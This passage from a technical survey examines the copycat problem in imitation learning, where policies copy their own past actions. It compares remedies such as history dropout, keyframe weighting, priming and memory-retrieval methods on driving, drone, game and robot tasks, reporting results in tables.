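In a small experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a network on points from the curve 1.5x⁵ + 2x, with x between 0 and 1, where it nearly coincides with 1.5x⁴ + 2x. They then tested it between 1 and 2, where the curves separate. When the network received x⁵ as an extra input, or hint, it followed the first curve, with an error of 0.24. When it received x⁴, it followed the second, with an error of 0.26 against that curve and 9.06 against the correct one. Both curves fit the training data well, and the hint determined which one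 the network learned. Wen and colleagues name poorly chosen hints as the method's main limitation.

The two 2022 studies used the same CARLA test, without the car's speed as an input, and report the same figures for the older methods. Timeouts are runs in which the car ran out of time without crashing, often because it stopped and never restarted.

| Policy | Routes completed (%) | Timeouts per 100 |
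|---|---|---|
| One frame | 13.1 | 11.1 |
| Seven frames, no remedy | 34.1 | 36.1 |
| Adversary | 31.2 | 35.3 |
| History dropout | 35.6 | 20.3 |
| Keyframe weighting | 41.9 | 24.8 |
| Priming | 49.3 | 12.0 |
| Residual action prediction | 52.0 | – |
| DAgger, 150,000 labels | 42.7 | 23.0 |

Priming cut timeouts to almost the level of the one-frame policy, which has no history to copy from. The gap between priming and residual action prediction is too small to rank them with three training runs per method. A much simpler baseline averaged predictions from the full history with predictions from the latest frame alone. It completed 41.7% of routes, about the same as keyframe weighting.

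These figures are now mainly of historical interest because all the policies used a 2019 driving network, and Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that other systems already scored higher on CARLA. The comparisons are also not independent, since Chuan Wen and Yang Gao co-wrote all three papers that introduced keyframe weighting, residual action prediction and priming.

### Hiding the past or penalising its use

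History dropout hides past inputs at random during training. *ChauffeurNet* applied it to the car's past positions. The policy must learn to act without the hidden inputs, but copying the previous action is still just as accurate when they are visible. This may be why policies trained with dropout timed out less often in CARLA but did not complete many more routes.

Dropout's effect also depends on the current observation. Hiding the past evidently does more harm when that observation lacks information the policy needs. On HalfCheetah from images, where a single frame shows no velocity, dropout cut the reward from 615 to 96. In the priming study, HalfCheetah policies received noisy velocities in every observation, and dropout raised the reward from 639 to 1,215.

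Seo and colleagues (2023) leave the past visible but penalise the policy for retaining too much of it. Their past-action leakage regularisation adds a term to the cloning loss:

minimise cloning loss + α × dependence(φ_t, a_{t−1} | a_t)

Here φ_t is the network's internal summary of the history, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term measures how much information φ_t contains about the previous action beyond what the current action provides. Training against the adversary that receives the current action targets the same dependence, but Seo and colleagues estimate it directly with a statistical measure instead of training a second network.

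*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) gives two examples of existing remedies, *ChauffeurNet*'s dropout and this penalty. Its own baseline combines imitation with reinforcement learning, so it is not trained on recordings alone.

### Masked objects and human gaze

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) introduces OREO, which addresses causal confusion in images more generally by making it harder for a policy to depend on any one object. OREO first trains a network to assign each image patch one of 512 codes. Patches that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code. While training the policy, OREO switches off each code with probability 1/2, which removes every patch that has it. If the previous action appears on screen as a digit, OREO hides that digit from the policy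 about half the time during training.

Park, Seo and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on screen. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player, the average score was 73.2 for ordinary cloning, 91.7 for DropBlock (which hides random patches without regard to objects) and 105.6 for OREO. The medians were much closer, at 49.8 for DropBlock and 51.2 for OREO, so a few games account for much of OREO's lead. Most of the experiments gave the policy a single frame, so they test a visible shortcut rather than one the policy infers from its history.

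Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use the demonstrator's eyes to show the policy where to look. An eye tracker records where the person is looking, and the method turns those points into a mask that is bright around them. The mask also includes fainter spots from the frames just before and after, because people remember what they have just looked at and often look early at what will matter next. The training loss has two parts:

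loss = cloning loss + λ × (network's activity map − gaze mask)²

The activity map shows which parts of the image the network responds to most strongly. The second part of the loss pushes that map towards where the person looked. Once trained, the policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and retested OREO on those games. With the previous action on screen, GABRIL improved on ordinary cloning by an average of 27.1%. OREO improved on it by an average of 11.3%, but scored below it on four games. Combining the two methods gave a 29.3% improvement, so they seem to help in partly different ways. In CARLA, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the recordings and 8.5% on new ones.

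Banayeeanzade and colleagues state that GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem, in which the misleading information is spread over time. Gaze can direct a policy's attention to the car ahead and away from a dashboard light, but a policy that receives several frames of the car ahead can still infer its own speed from them.

### No guarantee from recordings alone

The theoretical objection to all these methods is that recordings can't guarantee how a policy will behave in situations the demonstrator never reached. The methods' proofs rest on conditions that real training may not meet. The proof for priming uses a simplified model of a neural network. The proof for GABRIL assumes that distractions never affect where people look and that the policy's features can be recovered exactly from the gaze mask. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that neither assumption holds in practice.

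The five-arm bandit shows how a fix can help and still give the wrong answer. After one pull and a negative signal, a clone repeats the pull 72% of the time, although the right figure for a learner that chose the arm itself is 11%. Suppose training counts every change of arm five times. The chance of repeating becomes

0.72 / (0.72 + 5 × 0.28) = 34%

This is better but still too high. A weight of about 21 would lower it to 11%. But after a *positive* signal, the right weight is about 12, so no single weight is correct in both cases.

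A method without a guarantee may still work best in practice. In the 2022 driving tests, priming and residual action prediction both completed more routes than DAgger, even though DAgger had 150,000 extra labels from the demonstrator. DAgger's guarantee depends on the policy's accuracy in the states it reaches, and these policies were far from perfect there.

### Weighting and dropout on a drone

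Guo and colleagues noted in November 2026 that nobody has shown that these fixes transfer from one kind of shortcut to another. That same month, Lee reported trying two of them on the drone policy that had copied its last command. Both attempts followed three rounds of DAgger, which had not removed the shortcut on the demonstrator's frames either.

Lee repeated the input-replacement test on policies trained with dropout on the drone's state and with keyframe weighting. With dropout, replacing the measured velocity changed the command by only 0.16 metres per second. Replacing the last command still changed it by 0.83, almost as much as the 0.85 in the original policy. With keyframe weighting, replacing the velocity changed the command by 0.49, and replacing the last command changed it by 0.88. Lee concludes that these fixes "moved the shortcut rather than removing it".

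The test measures what the policies relied on, not how well they flew. The drone received its last command directly as an input, while the driving policies in the CARLA experiments had to infer theirs from images, which may have made their shortcut easier to weaken. But direct access can't be the whole explanation, since random hiding helped the nuPlan planner of Cheng and colleagues, which received its speed, acceleration and steering angle as numbers.

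### A shortcut that more data cannot remove

Guo and colleagues studied a related shortcut in robots that learn from corrections while they work. A large pretrained base policy stays fixed, and a small network, the residual head, adds a correction to each base action. When the robot is about to make a mistake, a human operator takes over. The head then learns to predict the difference between the operator's action a_h and the base action a_b.

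Suppose the base is about to move a plug 5 millimetres to the right, but the operator moves it only 3. The correct output for the head is −2. It seems natural to let the head see the base action that it has to correct, but Guo and colleagues prove that this defeats the purpose. If Δ is the head's output, its error is

Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h

The right-hand side is the error of a policy trained to clone the operator's whole action. When the head receives a_b, it can subtract the 5, but it must then predict the operator's 3 from the images without help from the base. Learning the correction is therefore ordinary behavioural cloning. The two sides are equal for any number of examples, so more data does not change this.

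The remedy is to withhold the base action from the head. The head receives the images, the robot's state, the time step and the size of the base's intended movement, but not its direction. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base alone succeeded in 57.5% of runs. Adding the head raised success to 95.0%, but success fell to 40.0% when the head also received the base action. In many of the failed runs, the gripper hovered above the target and made small movements back and forth until time ran out.

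On a real robot that had to insert three kinds of plug, two hours of corrections raised success from 10.0% to 53.3%, with ten trials per plug. Retraining the base policy on the same two hours gave 20.0% success.

The proof shows that the two training problems are the same, but a full copy of the operator could still work well with enough corrections and a large enough head. The damage in these experiments came from training a small network on a whole task with only a few interventions. Even so, the head that saw the base action covered more of the target on average than the base did alone (50.9% against 39.3%).

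## Games: held keys, action history and long episodes

Players hold keys down in most real-time games, so copying the previous action predicts a recording very well. At 20 frames a second, if a player alternately holds and releases the forward key for two seconds at a time, copying is right on 39 of every 40 frames. Repetition is sometimes also the correct behaviour. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) note in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that getting one log from a tree in Minecraft takes 60 attack actions in a row.

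Games also last long enough to test memory. An hour of Minecraft at that frame rate is 72,000 actions, and the player sees only a small part of the map at any moment. A program can count kills, crafted items or completed levels, so researchers can score many runs automatically. The designer can also choose whether the policy receives the previous action, unlike in the Atari tests that drew it on the screen.

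### An attention mask over past actions

*Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) introduced Pixels2Play-0.1, a transformer that plays 3D games from screen images, using a keyboard and mouse. They trained it by behavioural cloning, mostly on simple Roblox games and old MS-DOS titles. At first the policy received its past actions as input, and it predicted the recorded actions well but played badly. It played better after they hid its past actions.

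They did this with an attention mask, which determines which parts of its input a transformer can use at each point. Each step adds tokens for the new frame to the input, followed by tokens for the action, such as a key press or a mouse movement. The policy produces the action tokens one at a time, and each can depend on the ones before it in the same step, so the mouse movement can fit the key presses. The mask lets the policy use earlier images but not the action tokens from earlier steps.

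The policy can still infer past actions from past frames, and Yue and colleagues did not measure how much it still copied them. Setting up automatic scoring for even one game takes a long time, so they evaluated the policy mainly by watching it play, and rated it at the level of a novice human.

Hiding past actions from a policy has a drawback, for example in the racing game Need for Speed. Players can shift into gear at any point in the countdown before a race, and the longer they have waited, the more likely they are to shift. A policy that can't see its past actions can't learn this rising probability.

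Suppose the countdown lasts 60 frames, players are equally likely to shift on any of them, and the screen doesn't show the gear. A policy that remembers its actions can shift with probability 1/60 on the first frame, 1/59 on the second if it hasn't yet shifted, and so on up to 1 on the last. Without that memory, the best match to the recordings is 1/60 on every frame, and the chance of never shifting is

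(59/60)^60 ≈ 36%

The policy shifts exactly once in 37% of races and more than once in the rest. As in the example of the coffee scoops, more recordings would not help. Yue and colleagues found that their policy still played adequately without past actions, and they expected to restore them once they had larger models and more data.

### Restoring past actions at a larger scale

For a 2026 follow-up, Yue and colleagues recorded more than 8,300 hours of people playing dozens of games. The new policy receives the last 200 steps, or ten seconds, including the action taken at each one. Its mask hides only the action it has to predict.

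With past actions restored to its input, the policy held keys for several frames before switching, and its play looked more human than that of a policy that saw only images. The evidence is a set of videos rather than a score. Yue and colleagues still saw strong causal confusion when they had little training data and when they left out the action decoder, a small separate network that turns the transformer's output into keys and mouse movements.

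Human corrections, inspired by DAgger, may also have helped. An annotator watched a trained policy play, took over when it got stuck, and handed control back. Training used only the annotator's actions as targets, and these runs made up less than 1% of the data.

To study copying under controlled conditions, Yue and colleagues built a small version of the brake-light problem, with an obstacle in place of the pedestrian and three random numbers added to the input. The score for a trained network is

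c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.01 in the second scores log 90, or about 4.5. One that follows the light scores below zero. Deeper networks learned to respond to the obstacle sooner, while a network with no hidden layers made no progress, even though it could represent the correct policy. The training process seems to have caused this failure, rather than the limited data or limited model that Spencer and colleagues blamed for such failures. This is puzzling because the usual training loss for such a simple network has no poor solutions to get stuck in, but training may just have been too slow.

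In a real game, it is much harder to say exactly what should cause each action, so Yue and colleagues used a cruder measure for the large models. They took recorded sequences and replaced each frame, with probability 1/2, by one from another scene in the same game. They left the recorded actions unchanged and measured how far the policy's predictions moved:

score = Σ KL( π(frames, actions) ‖ π(altered frames, actions) )

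KL measures the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and the sum covers ten points in each of 32 sequences. A policy that relied only on its past actions would score zero.

They trained models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of about 500 million frames. The score generally rose with model size and data, except on the smallest dataset (about 30 million frames). Prediction error fell steadily with more data. According to the curve they fitted for the largest model, doubling the number of frames removes about 15% of the error that more data could remove.

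Larger models also tended to play better. In a racing game built for testing, the largest averaged 36.8 seconds a lap and the smallest 41.1, and human judges preferred how the larger models played. Depth alone can't explain the trend in the score, since the 600-million-parameter model has 9 layers and the 300-million-parameter model has 20.

These results suggest that scale weakens the shortcut, but the score measures only how strongly a policy reacts to images, not whether it reacts to the right things in them. The score kept rising even after the models began to overfit. Yue and colleagues also report no scores for a policy of the same size without past actions, so the study doesn't show how much those actions improved play.

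### Quake with a third of a second of history

*Cortex* (Malyshau, 2026) tests how far a small policy can get with almost no memory, using the Quake recordings from the same dataset, about 475 hours. The policy has 11 million trainable parameters on top of a fixed image encoder. It makes ten decisions a second, each from four frames spanning 0.3 seconds, without seeing its past actions. Training used 517,048 of these four-frame windows, about 3% of those available, and took 3.3 minutes on one graphics card after the images had been encoded.

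Malyshau tested Cortex on the first level of Quake in 40 runs of up to two simulated minutes, with the game paused while the policy computed. A program read the player's position, health and kills from the game. Cortex never finished the level and died in 33 runs, but it killed at least one enemy in 38. Judging by its position, it got through the opening door and the button room and down past a gate in every run.

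Malyshau then trained a version that also received the keys it was already holding as input. During training, Malyshau hid this input half the time, because otherwise the policy tended to keep repeating its previous keys. The table compares 20 runs of each version. The waypoints are 15 points along the level, numbered 0 to 14.

| | No past action | Previous action added |
|---|---|---|
| Median furthest waypoint | 5 | 5.5 |
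| Runs that got past the gate | 20 | 19 |
| Runs with a kill | 19 | 17 |
| Deaths | 15 | 16 |

Action history improved predictions of the recordings but did not consistently improve play. The differences in play were so small that they could easily be chance, so they aren't evidence of harm either. Doubling the window to eight frames similarly raised the held-out score for predicting which keys were down from 0.588 to 0.597 (out of 1), but the policy got no further through the level in a test with only four runs per version.

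Malyshau also ran the smallest model that Yue and colleagues had released, which sees ten seconds of images and actions. In five runs it got no further than waypoint 3, and it once stood still for 34.5 seconds, while Cortex never stood still for more than 3.9 seconds. This resembles the car that stays stopped, but it could also have other causes, because this model is larger than Cortex, had learned many games, and used different image sizes and controls. When both policies started one minute into the level, the larger model got slightly further than Cortex.

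### Earlier policies in Counter-Strike, Minecraft and NetHack

Three older projects gave their policies longer memories. Their agents are now mainly of historical interest as players, but two of the projects compared different kinds of memory.

Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained a policy to play the shooter Counter-Strike on 95 hours of play from public servers, then refined it on a few hours from a skilled player. Their first version, which received several stacked frames, aimed well when standing still but often got stuck in doors and corners when moving around the map. Switching to a recurrent network largely solved this, though adding a second recurrent layer generally made play worse. They give no scores for the comparison between stacked frames and recurrence, and they report no single-frame result, so the effect of having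 no memory is unknown.

OpenAI's Video PreTraining used about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web. The videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so Baker and colleagues trained a separate network to infer the actions from the frames before and after each one. The policy was a transformer that took only images as input. It processed each video in segments and could use information stored from earlier segments. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour-long test run, compared with 5.44 for experienced players.

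People pressed no key and left the mouse still in 35% of frames, but an early version of the policy often did so in more than 95%. Baker and colleagues removed such frames from the training data, which made the policy idle less and craft more items.

This looks like copying from past frames, but they found another cause, which is that their first design chose each key independently. Suppose half of players press "forward" and "attack" together, while the other half press "left" and "drop". A policy that presses each of the four keys with probability 1/2 will press none of them 1/16 of the time, although no player does that. In their tests, a policy that chose keys independently still did nothing in many frames, even after they removed from its training data every frame where the player did nothing. They varied the training data and how the policy chose actions, but did not test the policy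 without its memory.

NetHack, a turn-based dungeon game, is the best test of long memory. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, recorded about 110,000 games played by AutoAscend, a hand-written program that switches between strategies such as fighting and exploring. A typical game lasted about 27,000 steps. Their best cloned policy combined a transformer with a 64-step context and a recurrent network that summarised the whole game so far. It scored 1,318 points on average, twice the 658 of a recurrent network alone but far below AutoAscend's 8,556.

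When Piterbarg and colleagues removed the recurrent network, the transformer's performance fell sharply. This is good evidence that 64 steps were not enough, but it isn't a pure test of memory. They had trained the recurrent network beforehand, so removing it also removed what it had learned about the game.

Scale helped less here than in the study by Yue and colleagues. Increasing the transformer's layers from three to six lowered the score, and the gains from more recorded games were levelling off at around 1,000 points. Each policy trained for only 48 hours on one graphics card, but scores had stopped improving by then.

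### What policies copied without memory

In at least one Counter-Strike study, adding memory made a policy less like the human players. For *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024), Durst, Xie and colleagues trained a transformer on 123 hours of professional play to control the movement of both teams. They gave it only the current game state, to prevent it from repeating recent actions. Fifteen evaluators rated its movement as more human than that of the game's own bots or a carefully scripted alternative.

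Durst and colleagues then added past states to the input and measured how much the resulting play differed from human play. The difference rose from 8.2 to 11.8 for where players spent their time, from 6.7 to 7.4 for where they made kills, and from 4.9 to 7.7 for how long they survived. It fell only for the number of shots per kill, from 2.1 to 1.2. However, the policy received the positions of all living players, so it did not need to remember where an enemy had gone. Even so, expert evaluators noticed that the version without memory sometimes rechecked areas it had already cleared, or jittered back and forth.

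*NitroGen*, a policy trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, is competent at combat, precise jumping and exploring unfamiliar worlds. According to Malyshau, it was trained with a single frame of context and predicts 16 actions at a time. Together with the Quake and Counter-Strike results, this suggests that policies can copy much of combat, positioning and short-range navigation with little or no history.

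There is much less evidence that memory is necessary. It is strongest for sustained play in NetHack and weaker for getting around the Counter-Strike map, where Pearce and Zhu report only observations. The gear shift requires memory if the screen doesn't show the gear, but Yue and colleagues offered it as an example and did not test it. None of these studies showed a policy learning to search without repeating itself or to keep track of a hidden enemy. Pearce and Zhu's policy had a recurrent memory, but it quickly forgot enemies that moved behind cover.

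## Long histories in robot data: missing coverage and selective memory

A robot looking for keys in a row of drawers has to search without repeating itself, which none of the game policies had to do. Past camera frames could show the policy where the robot has already looked, but with robot data, adding them to the input often makes the policy worse. In *Long-Context Robot Imitation Learning by Focusing on Key History Frames*, the published version of *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to missing coverage, meaning that the demonstrations contain too few of the histories the robot will produce when it acts on its own.

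On this account, copying the previous action is only one shortcut that a long history allows. A policy might also learn to move on to the second drawer about 15 seconds into the run. That would work in nearly every demonstration but fail whenever the robot needs three attempts to open the first drawer.

### 59,049 histories

Suppose a task has ten stages, and each can go in three ways: the robot succeeds at once, after one miss, or after two. The number of possible histories is

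3^10 = 59,049

If a task has 10 stages and each can go one of three ways, there are 59,049 possible histories. Two hundred demonstrations, a common number for one robot task, can include at most about 0.3% of them. With 20 stages, there would be about 3.5 billion histories.

The demonstrations also cover a narrow range of histories, because skilled operators seldom miss. If an operator succeeds on the first try in 90% of stages, 35% of the demonstrations contain no misses, and only about 1.3% (two or three out of 200) have misses in four or more stages. A trained policy that succeeds on the first try in 60% of stages will have misses in four or more stages in 62% of its runs. Most of its runs therefore end with a kind of history that was rare in the training data.

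This affects a memoryless policy less, because a miss that leaves the scene unchanged also leaves the policy's input unchanged. If the policy has a history, the miss stays in its input until it passes out of the window, and may make another miss more likely. In the bound from Spencer and colleagues, the history becomes part of the state, so C, the largest ratio of the learner's visits to the demonstrator's visits for any state, can become very large.

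A network doesn't need an example of every history, so the count can overstate the problem. To choose the next stage, the network needs only the number of stages completed, and every full demonstration includes all 11 possible values. But clean demonstrations do little to make the network learn that number in particular, because elapsed time, the number of arm movements and the number of completed stages all rise together, and any of them will predict the next action.

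### Losing count of the buttons

Mark and colleagues looked for this failure in diffusion policies on three simulated tasks that require memory. In one, the robot enters the password 1112134 on a grid of nine buttons that change places between runs. The policy with plain history received the current frame and four earlier ones, spaced one second apart. After training the policy, the researchers fitted a classifier to predict the number of buttons pressed so far from the policy's internal features.

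On held-out demonstrations, the classifier identified the count accurately whether the policy predicted actions in chunks of 10 or 50. On the policy's own runs, the classifier's error was 2.9 times as high with chunks of 50 and 7.2 times as high with chunks of 10, where it did little better than guessing. Shorter chunks also made the plain-history policy perform much worse, but hardly affected an "oracle" policy that received the true count.

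Long chunks evidently do more than reduce the number of decisions at which errors can build up. A policy that learned to predict 50 actions, but carried out only 10 before predicting again, still did much better than one trained on chunks of 10. Predicting further ahead seems to change what the network takes from its history. A likely reason is that the last movement predicts the next fifth of a second very well but a full second less well, so the network has to find out where it is in the task. (On the real robot in the same study, 50 actions last one second.)

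To save computation, designers often train the image encoder on single frames and freeze it before adding a history. On the password task, this approach lowered the score from 55.5% to 43.5%, apparently because past frames require different features from the current one.

Even with long chunks and a trainable encoder, the policy lost count more often on its own runs than on demonstrations. If the training objective were at fault, teaching the policy the count directly should help. Mark and colleagues added a loss that trained the encoder to predict the true number of buttons pressed. Accuracy rose on held-out demonstrations but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own runs; guessing among seven values would give about 14%. The task score fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

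The score is hard to interpret because it is the share of digits in the right position, and four of the password's seven digits are 1. A robot that pressed 1 seven times would score 57%. The fall in the classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on the repeated 1s, and it is the more informative result.

Mark and colleagues conclude that coverage is the bottleneck, because changing the objective cannot supply histories that the recordings lack. The result fits that view. If several features predict the count equally well in clean demonstrations, training the policy harder to predict it may only strengthen its reliance on the easiest one. But the experiment tested only one extra loss on one task, and a badly weighted loss can damage a policy for other reasons. A later experiment, in which policies learned to answer questions about the past, had the opposite result.

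### Drawers, marshmallows, mugs and a puzzle

On a real two-armed robot, policies with plain history did slightly worse on average than policies with no history. The four tasks were searching six drawers for keys, dropping exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then pressing a button, swapping the mug in a coffee machine for another, and taking apart a stack of three coloured pieces and rebuilding it in the original order. Each policy trained on 200 demonstrations of a task, or 250 for the marshmallow task. Plain-history policies received four or five past frames, spread over 12 to 40 seconds. The table also includes past-token prediction, which trains the policy to also predict its past actions. Figures are in per cent.

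| Policy | Drawer search | Marshmallows | Mug replacement | Stacking puzzle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 11.1 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Plain history | 0.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| Past-token prediction | 0.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 31.8 |
| Key events | 33.3 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 53.6 |

The last row is Big Picture Policies, the method Mark and colleagues propose. They describe it as 70% better than the best alternative. This is a relative improvement, from 31.8% to 53.6%, or about 22 percentage points.

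The puzzle column gives the average share of the task completed, while the columns for the other three tasks give success rates. According to the appendix of *BPP*, the key-event policy and past-token prediction each finished the whole puzzle in 2 of 18 attempts, and the other two policies never did. If full successes replace the partial scores, the four policies' averages become about 13%, 8%, 22% and 42%. The ranking stays the same, and the key-event policy still succeeds about twice as often as the next best.

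Policies failed differently with and without history. Memoryless policies opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly, or pressed the button after one handful. Plain-history policies missed more grasps and stalled after opening drawers. On the marshmallow task, a plain-history policy sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again after already succeeding. It seemed to be replaying the sequence of a demonstration regardless of what the camera showed, as a policy would if it had learned to follow the usual order of events.

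If coverage is the problem, more data should solve it. Mark and colleagues tested this on the mug task, for which they had collected 900 demonstrations from five operators. The plain-history policy got worse at first as they added demonstrations, perhaps because the new ones were more varied, but with enough of them it matched the key-event policy. This result is good evidence for the coverage account, and for Spencer and colleagues' view that data can correct such failures. But the mug task is the easiest of the four to cover, since the robot has to remember only which of two mugs was in the machine. A drawer search has many more relevant histories, and nobody has shown how many demonstrations that task would need.

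### The first frame of each event

Big Picture Policies shrinks the set of possible histories instead of collecting more of them. The designer decides which events matter in a task, such as picking up a mug or opening a drawer. Once a second, an off-the-shelf vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the latest and previous wrist-camera images and answers a yes-or-no question about the event. The system keeps a frame only when the answer changes from no to yes, so a drawer that stays open for ten seconds adds one frame rather than ten. The policy receives its current observation and these few keyframes.

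In the ten-stage example, a memory that kept one keyframe for each completed stage would not record the misses. The policy would get the same kind of input from a run with seven misses as from a run with none, and the demonstrations would cover input of that kind.

Gemini takes three to five seconds to answer, so the newest keyframe always arrives late. To prepare the policy for this, training hides each keyframe until three seconds after the event. With φ(o) = 1 for a yes, the keyframes available at time t in training are

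K_t = { k ≤ t − 3 s : φ(o_k) = 1 and φ(o_{k−1}) = 0 }

Without the delay, a policy could learn to react to an event the moment it happens, and then wait for a frame that hasn't arrived. Using fewer frames also shortens training. On the drawer task, training took 12.8 hours, compared with 21.7 for plain history and 10.0 for the current frame alone.

When Mark and colleagues repeated the classifier test on two simulated tasks, the key-event policy tracked its progress about as well on its own runs as on demonstrations, while the plain-history and past-token-prediction policies did much worse on their own runs. In one password task, the key-event policy outperformed the oracle that received the true count. Mark and colleagues suggest that keyframes may be easier to learn from than a count.

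Most of the method's remaining failures came from gaps in the demonstrations. The robot sometimes dropped the keys inside a drawer, which never happened in training, or repeatedly failed to open one. Less often, Gemini mistook an empty-handed drop for a handful of marshmallows, and the robot pressed the button too early. The delay hurt some mug trials, where the robot had to make its next choice soon after the grasp. On the mug task, replacing the detected keyframes with the first frame of the run, which shows where both mugs started, raised success from 60% to 70%. That difference is small for a robot experiment, so detection errors probably weren't the main limit on performance.

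Keyframes discard whatever happens between events. A failed grasp leaves no keyframe unless the designer has asked for one, so the policy can't use the failure to adjust its next attempt. Mark and colleagues suggest storing short clips for such cases.

The table's comparison with plain history is also uneven, because the designer told the key-event policy which moments matter, while the plain-history policy had to learn this from 200 demonstrations. The gain therefore comes from a person's knowledge of the task as well as from a smaller input. Mark and colleagues wrote the questions by hand, but they expect that language models could write them for new tasks.

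### Frames chosen by a planner

In *MemER* (Sridhar, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the model that plans the robot's steps also chooses which frames to store. About once a second, this fine-tuned vision-language model receives the last eight frames and up to eight stored ones. It writes a short instruction, such as "look inside the center bin", and nominates recent frames to keep. The system groups nominations that lie within five frames of one another and stores only the middle frame of each group. If the model nominates frames 1, 3, 3, 4 and 10, the system stores frames 3 and 10.

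A second policy, adapted from π0.5, carries out the instruction. It receives only the current frame, so it has no past actions to copy. Any shortcut has to arise in the planner, which chooses among a small set of instructions rather than among movements.

Sridhar and colleagues trained both models on 50 demonstrations per task, plus some corrections for the low-level policy, and ran 20 trials of each of three tasks. When the robot had to put set numbers of scoops of two foods into bowls, it made one wrong scoop in total. The planner made 61 wrong scoops with no history, 26 with the last eight frames, and 12 with the last 32 frames. When the robot had to find three objects in each trial, it retrieved 59 out of 60, compared with 47 for the 32-frame planner.

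The long-window planner may have lacked information it needed, so these gaps don't measure the effect of spurious correlation alone. Its 32 frames cover about 16 seconds, while the tasks require minutes of memory. A much longer window would have been too slow for the robot.

The planner did take a shortcut when its memory also included its own earlier instructions, and wrong scoops rose from 1 to 13. After a retry or a freeze, it tended to continue in the order it knew from the demonstrations, even when the scene required a different step. The plain list of past instructions in MEM had failed for a similar reason. Fine-tuning on near-perfect demonstrations also made the planner worse at handling retries and freezes. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with those of the original model, 80% to 20%, improved or maintained performance on all three tasks.

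MemER's planner sees the stored frames but passes their content to the low-level policy only as words. Mark and colleagues object that the robot will fail if it needs memory within a single step, for instance to put a plate back at its exact original angle. They also wrongly describe the memory itself as language-only. The low-level policy's lack of access to the stored frames may explain why MemER did well on counting in *RoboMME* but poorly on retracing a pattern. MemER also has no way to delete frames, which Sridhar and colleagues expect to matter in tasks that last hours.

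The researchers still decided, for each type of instruction, whether its last frame was worth remembering, and used these rules to label the planner's training data. But the planner seems to have learned something more general than the rules. When the researchers swapped the objects between two tasks, the planner trained on all tasks together reached 82% of the maximum score, compared with 59% for planners trained on one task each.

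### Retrieval by similarity

Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, dispense with rules about events. Their policy, HALO, adds to its memory every eight steps and keeps everything, up to 3,840 entries in a run. At each decision the network turns the current observation and the task instruction into a query q, and each memory entry i into a key k_i and a value v_i. It then picks the eight entries whose keys best match the query and combines them:

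c = Σ w_i v_i, where w_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ exp(q · k_j)

Both sums run over those eight entries only, so every other entry has a weight of zero. This kind of lookup is called associative retrieval. Ordinary attention instead gives every entry some weight, so a run full of failed grasps can disturb every later decision.

A short list can still contain the wrong entries, so Shah and colleagues also train the policy to answer questions about the past, such as where the olive oil was in frame 58. A language model writes the questions from descriptions of the demonstrations, and a second model removes poor ones. Each task has 20,000 to 30,000 questions. The policy uses the same retrieval for answers and actions, so learning to find the olive oil for a question should also help when the policy has to fetch it.

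The table gives success rates in per cent over 50 simulated runs per task.

| Memory | Fetch an object seen earlier | Return an object to its container | Store a set number | Heat for a set time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 26 | 23 | 12 | 27 | 22 |
| Text summaries | 36 | 13 | 21 | 0 | 18 |
| Hand-written rules for what to keep | 68 | 15 | 21 | 13 | 29 |
| Whole history in one embedding | 53 | 25 | 17 | 40 | 34 |
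| Top eight entries, no questions | 42 | 29 | 17 | 37 | 31 |
| Top eight entries and questions | 64 | 32 | 26 | 40 | 41 |

Limiting retrieval to eight entries raised the average from 22% to 31%, and adding the questions raised it to 41%. Without the questions, retrieval did no better than compressing the whole history into one embedding. HALO's lead over compression may therefore come from the extra training rather than from keeping every entry. On a real robot, with 20 trials of each of five tasks, HALO averaged 55% and an ordinary transformer averaged 36%. One of these tasks was to heat a stove for four, six or eight minutes.

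HALO's questions helped, whereas teaching the policy the true count in the password experiment did severe harm. This may be because a shortcut can satisfy the count objective more easily. Elapsed time predicts the number of button presses quite well, but not where a bottle stood in frame 58. HALO's questions also cover many facts at randomly chosen moments, and its retrieval is limited to eight entries. No experiment has tested this explanation. Together, the two results show that extra training on the past can help or harm, and they weaken the claim that only better coverage can help.

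Training on questions first and actions afterwards gave 44% on the fetching task, hardly more than the 42% without questions. Training on both together gave 64%. The policy seems to forget how to retrieve the right entries unless training on the questions continues.

Shah and colleagues offer less direct evidence that HALO relies on fewer spurious correlations. In one visualisation, the ordinary transformer's action depended on the position of a tissue roll, while HALO's depended on the bottle it had to fetch. They also measured how far the robot's actions drifted from the demonstrator's, on a scale where 0 means identical. Retrieving only the top entries lowered the drift from 0.07 to 0.06, a very small change. More persuasively, memory failures on the real fetching task fell by 25 percentage points and manipulation failures by 8.

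The right number of entries is uncertain. Success was 40% with 4 entries, 52% with 8, 48% with 12, 33% with 16 and 44% with 24. A policy with too few entries lacks context, but the higher success rate with 24 entries than with 16 suggests that chance accounts for some of the variation.

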